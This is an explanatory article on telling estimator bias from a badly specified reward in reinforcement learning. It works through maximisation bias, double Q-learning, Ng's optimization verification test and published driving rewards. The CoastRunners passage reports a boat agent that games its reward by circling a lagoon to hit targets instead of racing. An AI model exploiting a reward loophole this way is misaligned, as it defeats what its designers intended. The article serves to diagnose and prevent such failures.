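# Telling estimator bias from a bad reward in reinforcement learning

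## Rewards, objectives and estimators

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions lead to a high total reward, where the reward is a numerical signal. Engineers have used it to build game players and robot controllers. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a central mechanism for adapting large language models to human preferences and reasoning tasks.

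Agents sometimes learn behaviour that their designers did not want. This can happen because the reward is bad, so that the unwanted behaviour earns at least as much reward as the intended behaviour. It can also happen because the estimator is biased. A learning algorithm estimates the consequences of an action from samples, and several common formulas for doing this are wrong in a consistent direction. An agent can then settle on behaviour that earns less than the intended behaviour under the reward it trained on. Changing the reward fixes only the first problem. Similarly, a claim that some reward teaches models to deceive or ramble holds only if the reward caused the behaviour.

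A researcher can tell estimator bias from a bad reward by scoring the intended behaviour under the training reward, comparing the total reward the agent predicted with the total it collected, or rerunning the training with an unbiased estimator. These checks require separate terms for what the designers want, the numbers in the code and the agent's forecasts, because people often use "the reward" for all three.

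### Policies, returns and values

A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting: π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a when the environment is in state s. After each action the environment supplies a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward,

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward the further off it lies. The discount can decide which behaviour is best. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, set an exercise in which an agent chooses between a left loop that pays 1 and then 0 and a right loop that pays 0 and then 2. A lap is worth 1 on the left and 2γ on the right. With γ at 0.9 the right loop is better, with γ at 0.4 the left one is, and the rewards are the same in both cases.

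A value function gives the average return that a policy earns from a given starting point. There are two common forms, one for states and one for a state together with a first action:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]  and  Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a],

where E stands for the average over everything random in the environment and the policy. The objective, J(π), is the same average taken from the start of the task: the expected total training reward of the policy π, under the discount, time limit and penalties that the run declares. J is a fact about a policy and a reward. It has a definite value whether or not anybody has computed it.

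### Learning from samples

Nobody can compute J or Q exactly for a task of realistic size, so the agent estimates them from experience. The plainest way is to act, wait for the episode to end, and average the returns. Researchers call this Monte Carlo estimation. Bootstrapping is quicker. The agent updates its guess about one state from its guess about the next:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)],

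where α, the step size, sets how far each new observation moves the old estimate.

Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with a commuter. She leaves the office expecting a 30-minute drive, reaches her car five minutes later, sees rain, and now expects 40 minutes in all. She gets home after 43. A Monte Carlo learner waits for her arrival and moves the office estimate towards 43. A bootstrapping learner moves it towards 40 as soon as she sees the rain. The cost is that any error in the guess made at the car passes into the guess made at the office. As Shen and colleagues put the trade, Monte Carlo returns are unbiased and noisy, while bootstrapping cuts the noise and brings in bias whenever the value function is only approximate. For a fixed policy and a simple table of values the inherited error dies out with experience, and there are proofs of this. Trouble of a more stubborn kind starts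 when the update also takes a maximum, as it does in Q-learning, one of the most widely used algorithms:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)].

Here S′ is the next state, and the agent values it at the highest of its current estimates for the actions available there.

Policy-gradient methods, the family that dominates language-model training, adjust the policy directly. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, let p(τ) be the probability of a whole trajectory τ under that policy, and let R(τ) be its return. Then J = Σ p(τ)R(τ), and since ∇p = p∇ln p, the gradient of J is

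∇J = E[R(τ)∇ln p(τ)].

The environment's probabilities do not depend on θ and drop out, which leaves only the probabilities of the agent's actions. An agent can therefore follow an estimate of the gradient by acting, recording the return, and adjusting θ to make the actions it took more likely in proportion to that return. This is the REINFORCE algorithm, whose update is θ ← θ + αGₜ∇ln π(Aₜ|Sₜ). Its average step points in the direction of the true gradient, though individual steps vary widely around that average.

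Practitioners reduce the scatter by subtracting a baseline from the return, usually an estimate of V(s), so that the update depends on how much better an action did than is usual from that state. A baseline b that does not depend on the action does not change the average step, because E[b∇ln π] = bΣ∇π = b∇1 = 0. Other adjustments, such as the division by answer length in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method that compares several sampled answers to one prompt), change the average step, so it may no longer follow the gradient of J.

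### From intention to behaviour

Between what designers want and what an agent does there are several steps, and a fault can enter at each:

intended behaviour → training reward → objective → estimator → optimiser → learned behaviour

The intended behaviour is what the designers wanted, in a form that somebody could score, such as a set of concrete trajectories or a policy. The training reward is the numerical signal the run received, including the effects of every penalty, bonus and clipping rule. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) describes how DQN, a program that learned Atari games from the screen, clipped every reward to between −1 and +1. A move worth 100 points therefore gave it the same training reward as a move worth 1.

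Reward misspecification means that the training reward ranks some unintended behaviour at or above the intended one. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might learn to capture them and still lose the game. An agent trained on such a reward looks competent because it collects a high total and keeps doing so with more training, but a better algorithm produces a worse result from the designers' point of view.

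The objective can fail even where each single reward looks sensible. In another of the textbook's exercises, a designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discount, and finds that the robot does not get any faster. Escaping scores 1 whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand, so J does not favour faster escapes. The designer could fix this by adding a discount or by giving −1 per step, either of which would rank quick escapes higher. Whether the reward or the objective was at fault is partly a matter of taste. The case counts as misspecification by the definition above, since slow escapes rank level with the intended behaviour.

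An estimator is the formula that turns sampled experience into a value or a gradient for learning. Its bias is the difference between its average output and the true quantity. When this bias drives the agent's behaviour, the agent's predicted returns differ from the returns it receives, or its updates consistently push in a direction that lowers J, and the agent performs poorly on its own reward. Such behaviour is an algorithmic artefact, meaning that correct optimisation of the stated objective would not produce it.

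The optimiser is the procedure that changes the policy in response to the estimates, and it can only reach policies that the agent's design allows. Sutton and Barto describe a corridor of three states that look identical to the agent, with the effects of left and right reversed in the middle state and a reward of −1 per step. An agent that must favour the same action in every state, apart from 10% random moves, can follow only two policies, with values below −44 and −82. A policy that goes right with probability 0.59 has a value of about −11.6. The restricted agent could not follow that policy even with a new reward or a perfect value estimate.

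Shen and colleagues propose a coarser classification for language models. They sort every failure by whether it arises from the trajectories (how the method samples, reuses and constrains them) or from the reward. This works well for organising a literature, but it is too coarse for deciding whether to blame a reward, because the reward category includes both the reward signal and the advantage, which is the weight that the algorithm computes from the signal. Faults in the signal are the reward designer's responsibility, whereas faults in the weight come from the estimator and can do harm even when the reward is good.

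### Going left by mistake

This example of an estimator fault adapts one from Sutton and Barto, with the number of actions fixed so that the arithmetic is exact. An agent starts in state A, and the designers want it to go right. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left gives no immediate reward and leads to state B, where the agent picks one of ten actions. Each action ends the episode with a reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. Rewards are not discounted.

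The training reward is sound because the intended behaviour, going right, scores higher. J is 0 for a policy that goes right and −0.1 for a policy that goes left, whichever action the agent then takes at B.

Suppose the agent tries each of the ten actions in B once and, as Q-learning does, values B by the highest of its estimates. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the agent values B at −0.1 + 1.54 = 1.44 on average, although B's true value is −0.1. The agent has the correct value of 0 for going right, so it goes left whenever at least one of the ten samples is positive. Each sample has a 0.54 probability of being zero or below, so the probability that all ten are is 0.54¹⁰, or about 0.002. The agent therefore goes left in about 99.8% of runs.

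Sutton and Barto call this maximisation bias. It arises even though each of the ten estimates is unbiased. The largest sample is at least as large as the sample for the best action, so its average is at least as large as the best true mean, and strictly larger whenever chance can change which action has the largest sample. *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (2022) describes the error as estimating the expected maximum of the values instead of the maximum of the expected values. The bias grows with the number of actions, even when none of them is good. It would be 0.56 with two actions at B and 2.51 with a hundred.

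Averaging a million one-sample estimates does not remove the bias. The result is still about 1.44, while the true value is −0.1. Using more samples in each estimate does reduce the bias. With n samples per action, each action's average has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the bias is 1.54/√n. This falls slowly, dropping below 0.1, the margin by which right is better, only at about 237 samples per action, or 2,370 visits to a state that the agent should have avoided.

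Whether a bias of a given size matters depends on that margin. If the actions at B paid −2 on average, the one-sample agent would still overvalue B by 1.54, but its average estimate would be −0.46 and it would go left in about 21% of runs. Finding overestimation therefore does not by itself show that it caused the behaviour.

In the textbook's version of the task, Q-learning runs episode by episode, with a step size of 0.1 and one move in ten chosen at random. Averaged over 10,000 runs, the agent at first goes left far more often than right. Even late in training, it goes left about five percentage points more often than it should, partly because a constant step size keeps the estimates noisy however long the run. At a step size of 0.1, each estimate varies about as much as an average of 19 samples. The late excess is modest, probably because an agent that keeps taking the action with the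 highest estimate at B also keeps correcting that estimate.

In longer tasks, bootstrapping carries the error further. If B stood at the end of a corridor, the inflated value would pass back to every state that leads to it. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) notes that such updates can produce systematic overestimation that persists through training, and calls the problem pervasive in algorithms that learn to control. Researchers have measured this overestimation in Atari-playing agents by comparing predicted and realised returns.

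### Choosing with one sample set and valuing with another

The overestimate arises because the agent uses the same samples to pick the best-looking action and to estimate that action's value. If an action looks best because its samples happened to be high, those samples also inflate its estimated value. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt (2010) has the agent keep two independent sets of samples, pick the action that looks best in one set, and estimate that action's value from the other. Luck in the first set doesn't affect the second, so the estimated value of B averages −0.1, which is correct.

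In the learning algorithm built on this idea the agent keeps two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and tosses a coin at each step to decide which to update. For Q₁ the rule is

Q₁(S, A) ← Q₁(S, A) + α[R + γQ₂(S′, a*) − Q₁(S, A)],

where a* is the action that Q₁ ranks highest in S′. On the textbook's task this agent shows almost no unwarranted liking for left.

With one sample per action in each set, though, an agent that values B this way still goes left in about 46% of runs, because its estimate is a single draw with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1, which is positive 46% of the time. This estimate is unbiased but noisy. The plain maximum varies less, with a standard deviation of about 0.59, but it is biased. The double estimator's extra data does not explain its improvement, since an agent that pools both sets, giving two samples per action, and takes the maximum goes left in 99.7% of runs.

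| Samples per action (per set, for the double estimator) | Average value of B, maximum | Runs going left, maximum | Average value of B, double estimator | Runs going left, double estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 99.8% | −0.10 | 46% |
| 10 | 0.39 | 99.1% | −0.10 | 38% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 82% | −0.10 | 16% |
| 237 | 0.00 | 47% | −0.10 | 6% |
| 1,000 | −0.05 | 0.8% | −0.10 | 0.08% |

Removing the bias does not necessarily remove the mistake. At 237 samples the maximum averages zero, but nearly half the runs still go left because the estimates scatter on both sides of zero.

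The double estimator is exactly unbiased here only because all ten actions have the same mean. Sutton and Barto call it unbiased in the sense that its average equals the true value of the action it selected, which need not be the best action. *Cross Learning in Deep Q-Networks* (2020) explains that, in general, the estimator's average is a weighted average of the true means, with the selection probabilities as weights, so it cannot exceed the largest true mean. Suppose that B had two actions with means 0 and −1, and the agent drew one sample of each per set. It would select the worse action 24% of the time, so the double estimator would average −0.24, while the plain maximum would average +0.20, against a true maximum of 0. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) states that, for independent variables in general, the single estimator errs upwards and the double estimator errs downwards.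 According to *ADDQ* (2025), learning algorithms that use the double estimator also reduce overestimation and sometimes underestimate.

van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, shows that no estimator of the maximum expected value is unbiased for every kind of variable. A researcher who suspects maximisation bias can switch to an estimator with a different bias, add samples, or, in a problem as small as this one, compute the values exactly. The policy-gradient case is easier because REINFORCE gives an unbiased, though noisy, estimate of the gradient.

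### Other causes of the same mistake

The noise in the updates can be much larger than the gradient. Suppose a REINFORCE agent starts with even odds of going left or right, has one parameter controlling those odds, and picks at random at B. The true gradient is −0.025, which pushes the agent slightly to the right. An episode that goes right returns 0, so it changes nothing. An episode that goes left returns a draw with mean −0.1, and in 46% of cases that draw is positive and pushes the agent further left. The updates have a standard deviation of about 0.35, fourteen times the size of the gradient, so the noise only falls to the size of the gradient after averaging over about 200 episodes. A researcher who looked at a single short run might well see the agent drift left and conclude that the reward favours left. Across several random seeds, some runs would drift left and others right, and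 the researcher could look for bias in their average and variance in their spread.

Poor exploration leaves the agent without the data it needs. Suppose that the agent begins with an estimate of −1 for right and always takes the action with the higher estimate. Its estimate for left settles near the true value of −0.1, which is higher than −1, so it never tries right and never learns that right gives a reward of 0. The formula for left is accurate, and ten thousand more visits to B would not help. Exploration itself can also mislead an observer. The textbook's agent makes one move in ten at random, and because A has two actions, this alone sends it left from A 5% of the time. Those random moves do not reflect its estimates, and they disappear when somebody runs the learned policy without random moves.

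Too little training looks like bias, but it goes away with more training. Suppose that the agent starts with an estimate of +1 for left, picks actions at random at B, and moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards each return it collects. On average, the estimate first falls below zero at the 23rd visit. Until then, the agent goes left because of its initial estimate. A training curve that is still changing suggests too little training, but a flat curve does not prove that training is complete.

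Coding errors can occur in the estimator or in the reward. The value of a finished episode's final state is zero by definition. Shen and colleagues distinguish this case from an episode that a time limit interrupts, where the algorithm should use its estimate of the reward that would have followed. A program that confuses the two adds imaginary future reward at every ending or removes real future reward at every interruption. The fault is then in the program, which does not compute the published formula. A sign error in the reward code is a misspecified reward, even if the design document was correct, because the training reward is whatever the run received.

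Failure to generalise appears after training. An agent may learn to go right, collect the best possible return, and then go right in a new corridor where the two exits are swapped. François-Lavet and colleagues define a predictor's generalisation error as the difference between its error on the whole population of cases and its error on the sample it learned from. An agent's estimates can be excellent for the corridor it trained in and poor for the next, so checking only the training data will not reveal the problem. Checking whether the training reward ranked the intended behaviour first will not help either if the behaviour in question occurs only where the agent did not train.

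These causes also interact. Variance in the estimates produces maximisation bias, since the maximum of noise-free estimates would be correct. Biased estimates in turn affect exploration, because an agent visits the states it overvalues. An investigator who finds one cause should therefore check for others.

### Going left because it pays

Changing one number turns this example into a simple case of reward misspecification. The designers still want the agent to go right, but someone mistakenly sets the mean reward of the ten actions at B to +0.1 instead of −0.1. J is now 0.1 for a policy that goes left and 0 for one that goes right, so the unintended behaviour earns more training reward.

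With one sample per action and the plain maximum, the agent values B at 0.1 + 1.54 = 1.64 under the bad reward. It goes left in 99.96% of runs, compared with 99.8% under the good reward of −0.1. Someone who watches a few dozen agents will see all or nearly all of them go left in either version, and could give a persuasive explanation based on the reward in both cases.

The estimator overvalues B by 1.54 in the +0.1 version, just as it does in the −0.1 version. The bias is responsible for the choice in the −0.1 version, but in the +0.1 version a perfect algorithm would make the same choice. An investigator who measured the bias and stopped there would wrongly blame the algorithm in the +0.1 version, so finding estimator bias does not rule out a bad reward.

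The agent's behavior differs more between the two versions when there is more data. With one sample per action in each set, the double estimator sends the agent left in 46% of runs when the mean is −0.1 and in 54% when it is +0.1, a difference that would go unnoticed in a small experiment. With 1,000 samples, the figures are under 0.1% and over 99.9%.

The +0.1 reward is a mistake only because the designers wanted the agent to go right. If they had wanted it to visit B, +0.1 would be a good reward and −0.1 a bad one, and we would need to explain why an agent went right. Calling a reward misspecified therefore requires a statement of the intended behaviour that is definite enough to score. Here the statement is "go right", and going right scores 0 under either version of the reward.

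## Scoring the intended behaviour under the training reward

In the corridor with two exits, you can read off the intended behaviour's score directly. In a harder task, someone has to perform the behaviour before it can be scored. Andrew Ng's Stanford lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, describe an example with an autonomous helicopter. A team builds a simulator, chooses a cost function (the squared distance between the helicopter's position and the desired one) and runs a reinforcement-learning algorithm to find the controller with the lowest cost. The controller flies much worse than the team's human pilot, and the team does not know whether to work on the simulator, the cost function or the algorithm.

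Ng advises calculating the pilot's cost as well as the controller's. If the controller flies well in simulation but badly in the air, the simulator is at fault. If it also flies badly in simulation, the team compares the two costs. If the pilot's cost is lower, the algorithm has failed to minimise the cost. If the pilot's cost is the same or higher, a low cost does not mean good flying, and the team should change the cost function.

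Ng's (2018) practical handbook, *Machine Learning Yearning*, generalises the idea as the Optimization Verification test. In one example, a speech recogniser transcribes "I love machine learning" as "I love robots". The recogniser searches for the sentence with the highest score. There are too many sentences to try them all, but an engineer can score the correct one directly. If it scores higher than "I love robots", the search missed a higher-scoring sentence. Otherwise the scoring function is wrong. The handbook's helicopter example uses a reward instead of a cost, so higher is better, and the test compares J for the intended behaviour with J for the learned behaviour.

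### The inference

Written out, the argument has three premises and two possible conclusions.

1. The designers prefer the intended behaviour, as somebody actually performed it, to the learned behaviour.
2. Both scores use the training reward and objective of the run, and both behaviours face the same task.
3. The scores are accurate enough to show which is larger.
4. So if J(intended) > J(learned), a behaviour exists that earns more than the learned one, and the run did not maximise J.
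5. And if J(intended) ≤ J(learned), the training reward places a worse behaviour level with or above a better one.

Both conclusions follow from the premises, but both are limited. That the run did not maximise J does not show that the estimator is biased or that the reward is fine, though people are tempted to infer one or the other. The intended behaviour need not be optimal. Ng points out that it only has to be better than what the algorithm produced, which is why a decent human pilot is good enough.

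### A boat that scored by not racing

The test shows most clearly that a reward is bad when the learned behaviour outscores every version of the intended one. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes such a case in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players understand that the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way round the track.

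The 20% margin alone would not show that the reward is at fault, because the human players may have been mediocre. But OpenAI adds that the loop earns more than a boat can earn by completing the course normally. Even a more skilful human racing normally would therefore score less than the loop, so the reward is at fault. OpenAI's post leaves out some details that would matter more if the scores were closer. OpenAI does not give the number of races or the spread of scores, explain how it worked out the most that a normal race can earn, or say whether the agent trained on the raw game score or on a clipped or discounted version of it.

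### Clumsy demonstrations

When the intended behaviour scores lower than the learned policy, the result is harder to interpret because usually nobody knows the highest score that behaviour could reach. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for arriving and loses 0.1 for every second on the way. The learned policy scrapes a door frame and arrives in 40 seconds, scoring 6. A human operator steers the robot cleanly through the door in 50 seconds, scoring 5. The designers might conclude that the reward favours scraping. A practised operator then makes a clean run in 35 seconds and scores 6.5, which beats the learned policy. The first operator scored lower than the policy because of slow driving, which was not part of the intended behaviour.

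There are a few ways to guard against this. The demonstrator can see the training reward and try to score as high as possible while still behaving as intended. The investigator can collect many demonstrations and score the best of the policies that produced them, or calculate a ceiling on the score, as OpenAI did. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) suggest a tidier comparison. They take an observed trajectory that contains the bad behaviour, change it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and compare the two returns. If the original earns more, the reward probably has a loophole.

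The edited trajectory shows the same skill as the original outside the edited section, so clumsiness there doesn't affect the difference between their scores. Suppose the robot needs two extra seconds to slow down and miss the door frame. The edited run then takes 42 seconds and scores 5.8, against 6 for the original, so the reward favours scraping the frame by 0.2. The practised operator's score of 6.5 showed that the original run also fell short of the maximum. The algorithm and the reward are therefore both at fault, and an investigator who made only one of these comparisons would have found only one fault.

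### Ties

Ng counts a tie against the reward because a sound reward should give the better behaviour a strictly higher score. The maze robot that earned the same reward for escaping in ten steps or ten thousand is an example. But sampled scores are almost never exactly equal, and an interval that includes zero may only mean that the investigator ran too few episodes. The investigator should decide beforehand on the smallest difference that would matter. If the whole interval for J(intended) − J(learned) lies within that distance of zero, the two behaviours tie and the reward is at fault. If the interval includes zero but extends beyond that distance, the test is not yet conclusive.

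### When the intended behaviour scores higher

If the intended behaviour scores higher than the learned policy, training missed a better behaviour, but estimator bias is only one possible cause. Others are poor exploration, too little training, noisy updates and a model that cannot represent the behaviour. For example, a person who could tell apart the states of the textbook's three-state corridor would cross it in three steps and score −3. A policy that treats the states alike can score at most about −11.6, so the person would score higher even if the estimator were unbiased.

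An investigator can rule out some of these causes by training the same kind of model to imitate the intended behaviour and then scoring the imitation. If the imitation also beats the learned policy, the model was able to represent something better. The next step is to resume reinforcement learning from the imitation. If J holds steady or rises, the original run probably failed to find the behaviour because of poor exploration or a small training budget. If J falls in run after run, the updates are lowering the quantity they should raise, and estimator bias becomes a strong candidate, as does too large a step size.

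A higher score for the intended behaviour doesn't show that the reward is good either, because a third behaviour, which nobody may have thought of yet, may score higher than both. Suppose somebody had stopped training the CoastRunners agent early, when it was still drifting about and occasionally hitting a target. Human players would have easily outscored it, and the test would have correctly indicated a problem with the algorithm, since the agent was far from the maximum of J. But a team that responded by improving the algorithm would have ended up with the agent that circles the lagoon hitting targets.

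The easiest safeguard is to score more candidates. The investigator can list possible ways to exploit the reward (standing still, going in circles, ending the episode early, repeating whatever earns reward) and compute J for each. Training with a better algorithm on the same reward may reveal others. Outside small problems, nobody can search every policy, so the investigator can claim at most that the reward ranks the intended behaviour above every candidate they tried.

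Ng also recommends applying the test to each mistake separately and recording whether the correct output had the higher score. If the scoring function accounts for 95% of the mistakes and the search for 5%, even a perfect search would remove only about 5% of them. The same count works across a language model's prompts, where the average of J could hide a mixture of the two faults. Each prompt then needs several sampled answers, because a single comparison may depend on luck.

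### A crash against a parked car

Knox and colleagues applied the comparison to published rewards for autonomous driving without training an agent. They reviewed 19 papers, examined ten in detail and found that nine allowed the calculation. They then compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They assumed that any reasonable set of stakeholders would prefer the parked car to a guaranteed crash. Under seven of the nine rewards, the drive that crashed had the higher return.

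They constructed the trajectories by hand. A return is a sum, so they needed only the quantities that enter the formula, such as distance, speed, the length of a time step and the time limit, rather than a full sequence of states and actions. They took these from each paper where they could, and assumed a path of 1 km where the paper did not give a length. For the successful part of a drive, they assumed no unnecessary penalties and set the positive terms to their best values. These assumptions favour the crash, because half of that trajectory is a good drive, but most of the margins are too wide for this to change the order.

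The reward that came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how the sum works. It pays 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It subtracts 2 if the car moves entirely onto the pavement, 2 if it moves entirely into the other lane, and 0.00002 for total collision damage. A car that covers 500 metres, reaches 60 km/h, swerves into the other lane and wrecks itself therefore earns

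500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501,

while the parked car earns 0. About two metres of progress pay for both the swerve and the wreck.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Reach the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway driving | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| City driving with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
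| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

Reaching the destination has the highest return in every row. The CARLA reward gives a car that crashes on every trip a higher return than one that stays parked, and no improvement to the algorithm would change that. An investigator who compared a CARLA agent's crash only with a successful drive would miss this problem. They would find returns of 501 and 1,003, conclude correctly that the agent could have done better, and look for the fault in the algorithm. One of the seven rewards comes from a racing game, where, as Knox and colleagues note, real-world safety standards do not apply.

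Comparing single trajectories can miss a fault that appears once outcomes are uncertain. Knox's slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give a successful drive a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50, which is the order people would choose. A policy that succeeds on 90% of trips and crashes on 10% averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above the parked car, though most people would rather stay parked. With these returns, driving outscores parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six.

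Knox and colleagues worked out this break-even point for the two rewards that had ranked the parked car above the crash. They solved

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

for p, the success rate at which driving and parking are worth the same. For the intersection reward p is 0.83, which amounts to one collision every 0.11 km. The other reward, the most cautious of the nine, breaks even at about one collision per kilometre. By their rough estimates, that reward would still favour driving for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

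Some designers say that light collision penalties help learning, since an agent that still drives badly may learn to avoid heavy penalties by not moving. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can instead start the agent with a better policy, or raise the penalty gradually to its proper value as the driving improves. The reason for a light penalty doesn't matter when diagnosing the reward, because a penalty that helps early in training may still make the reward favour dangerous driving later.

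### Producing and scoring the intended behaviour

Human demonstrations are the obvious source of intended behaviour, but a script will do when the designers can describe precisely what they want, as with the parked car. For a language model, the source could be a model fine-tuned on good answers. The designers could also use a policy trained on a reward they already trust. Such a policy is easy to run thousands of times, but its training may have had faults, so people should still check its behaviour before treating it as intended.

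The score has to include every term used in the run, and discounting is easy to forget. Knox and colleagues left it out because they wanted to judge the task as the designers had specified it, although nearly all the papers had discounted future rewards during training. Diagnosing a particular run requires including the discount. If the CARLA car drives at a steady 60 km/h with a discount of 0.99 per tenth of a second, which is probably close to what the original agent used, the full drive earns about 166 for progress and the drive that ends in a crash earns about 158. Without discounting, they earn 1,000 and 500. The gap shrinks because the crash comes 30 seconds into the drive, when rewards count for only a twentieth of their value. An agent that crashes has therefore missed an improvement of 5%, which is a much smaller failure of optimisation than missing a doubling.

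A cap on rewards can reverse the ranking of two behaviours. In Knox's slides, a collision gives a reward of −1,000,000 and reaching the destination gives +1. If the training code limits every reward to between −1 and +1, as the Atari program did, a collision gives only −1. A car that arrives on 51% of trips and crashes on the rest then averages +0.02, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked. Without the cap, it would average about −490,000. Someone who scored the behaviours with the uncapped reward in the design document would therefore miss the reversal.

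Language-model training often adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The objective is then

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β E[ln π(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x)],

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward for the answer, π_ref the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. Some terms are hard to assign to the objective or the estimator, but a penalty that the run declares as part of its objective belongs in J. It depends on π(y|x), the probability that the policy gives this answer, and a transcript by itself has no such probability. Somebody has to supply a policy that produces it.

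The choice of policy can change the score from negative to positive. Suppose that r is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and β is 0.05. A person writes a good answer of 200 tokens (word fragments), and the reference model gives each token a probability of 0.3. A policy that always produces exactly this answer has a penalty of 0.05 × 200 × ln(1/0.3), or about 12, and scores −11. Suppose also that the reference model, in its own words, gives a good answer to this prompt 5% of the time. Sampling from it repeatedly and keeping the first good answer is also a policy. Its penalty is 0.05 × ln(20), or about 0.15, and it scores 0.85. No policy that always answers well has a smaller penalty. An investigator who scored only the person's transcript would wrongly conclude that the objective punishes good answers.

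The investigator should also start both behaviours from the same states. Designers often add a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ measures how promising a state is. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) shows that over an endless episode these terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If the two behaviours start from different states, this remaining term can differ between them and reverse their order. If an episode stops after T steps, γᵀΦ(s_T) is also left over, so a time limit can disturb the comparison even when the starting states match.

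How many trajectories the test needs depends on the size of the gap and the scatter. If the returns have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and the true gap is d, then roughly

n = 7.85(s₁² + s₂²)/d²

episodes of each behaviour give an 80% chance that a 95% interval for the gap will exclude zero. With average scores of 100 and 120 and standard deviations of 30, that is 36 episodes each. If the averages were 100 and 102, it would be more than 3,500. The report should give the gap with its interval, along with the number of episodes and the number of separate training runs. A thousand episodes from one trained policy describe that policy precisely and say very little about what the algorithm usually learns.

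The formula can give too narrow an interval when disasters are rare. Three hundred trips without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to about 1%. If a crash reduces the reward by 1,000, crashes at that rate could lower the true average by about 10, and the interval from the 300 trips would not account for them.

Published papers often leave out details that another researcher would need for this calculation. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one fully described its reward, discount, time step and rules for ending an episode. Knox and colleagues got the missing details by writing to the researchers. Eight of the ten papers added rewards for behaviour that seemed helpful, such as staying near the centre of the lane, and only three of these eight reported the returns of their trained policies. The other five measured performance in other ways,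 so a reader can't tell how much of an agent's collisions to attribute to poor optimisation rather than the reward.

### Measuring a whole ordering

A reward can rank one pair of behaviours correctly and many others wrongly. Muslimani and colleagues' paper of 2025 offers a measure that covers many pairs at once, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person says which of two trajectories is better, for a number of pairs, and the researchers check whether the reward's returns put each pair in the same order. The coefficient is

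(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)),

where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, Q the number on which they disagree, X₀ the number that tie only under the reward and Y₀ the number that tie only for the person. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement, and it needs no "true" reward for comparison.

Their example uses the same four options as Knox's slides: a successful drive, a parked car, a crash, and the policy that crashes 10% of the time. The reward reverses one of the six pairs, the parked car against the risky policy, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If the reward had tied that pair, the coefficient would have been 5/√30, or 0.91.

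The coefficient weights every pair equally, so it is a poor substitute for the direct comparison. Here, the single reversed pair is the one that determines whether a dangerous car should drive. The coefficient also depends on which trajectories are included. Ordinary CoastRunners races, from slow to fast, might give a coefficient of 1 if faster boats also hit more targets. But adding one lap of the lagoon to the set would reveal the flaw in the reward. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting trajectories that differ in kind, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world where an agent must find food and water, they found that 12 such trajectories gave coefficients that correlated highly with those from 1,200. An investigator diagnosing a particular failure should include both the learned and the intended behaviour.

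The measure seems to help people choose rewards. In the same grid world, 11 practitioners chose between two reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the functions and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. The "expert" preferences came from the task's own performance measure, so they were cleaner than human judgments would be. The researchers decided which reward was better by training agents with three algorithms and a range of settings. This was sensible, because a reward can look bad when the only problem is that one algorithm handles it badly.

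Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) later asked 11 practitioners to design a reward from scratch for Lunar Lander, a game in which a craft has to touch down on a pad between two flags (*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*). Each practitioner set the reward's eight weights. Six saw the coefficient after every change and five did not. Agents trained on the first group's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, against 20% for the second group's. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The 125 test attempts for each reward came from five training runs, all using the same algorithm, so the success rates reflect both the rewards and how well that algorithm optimised them.

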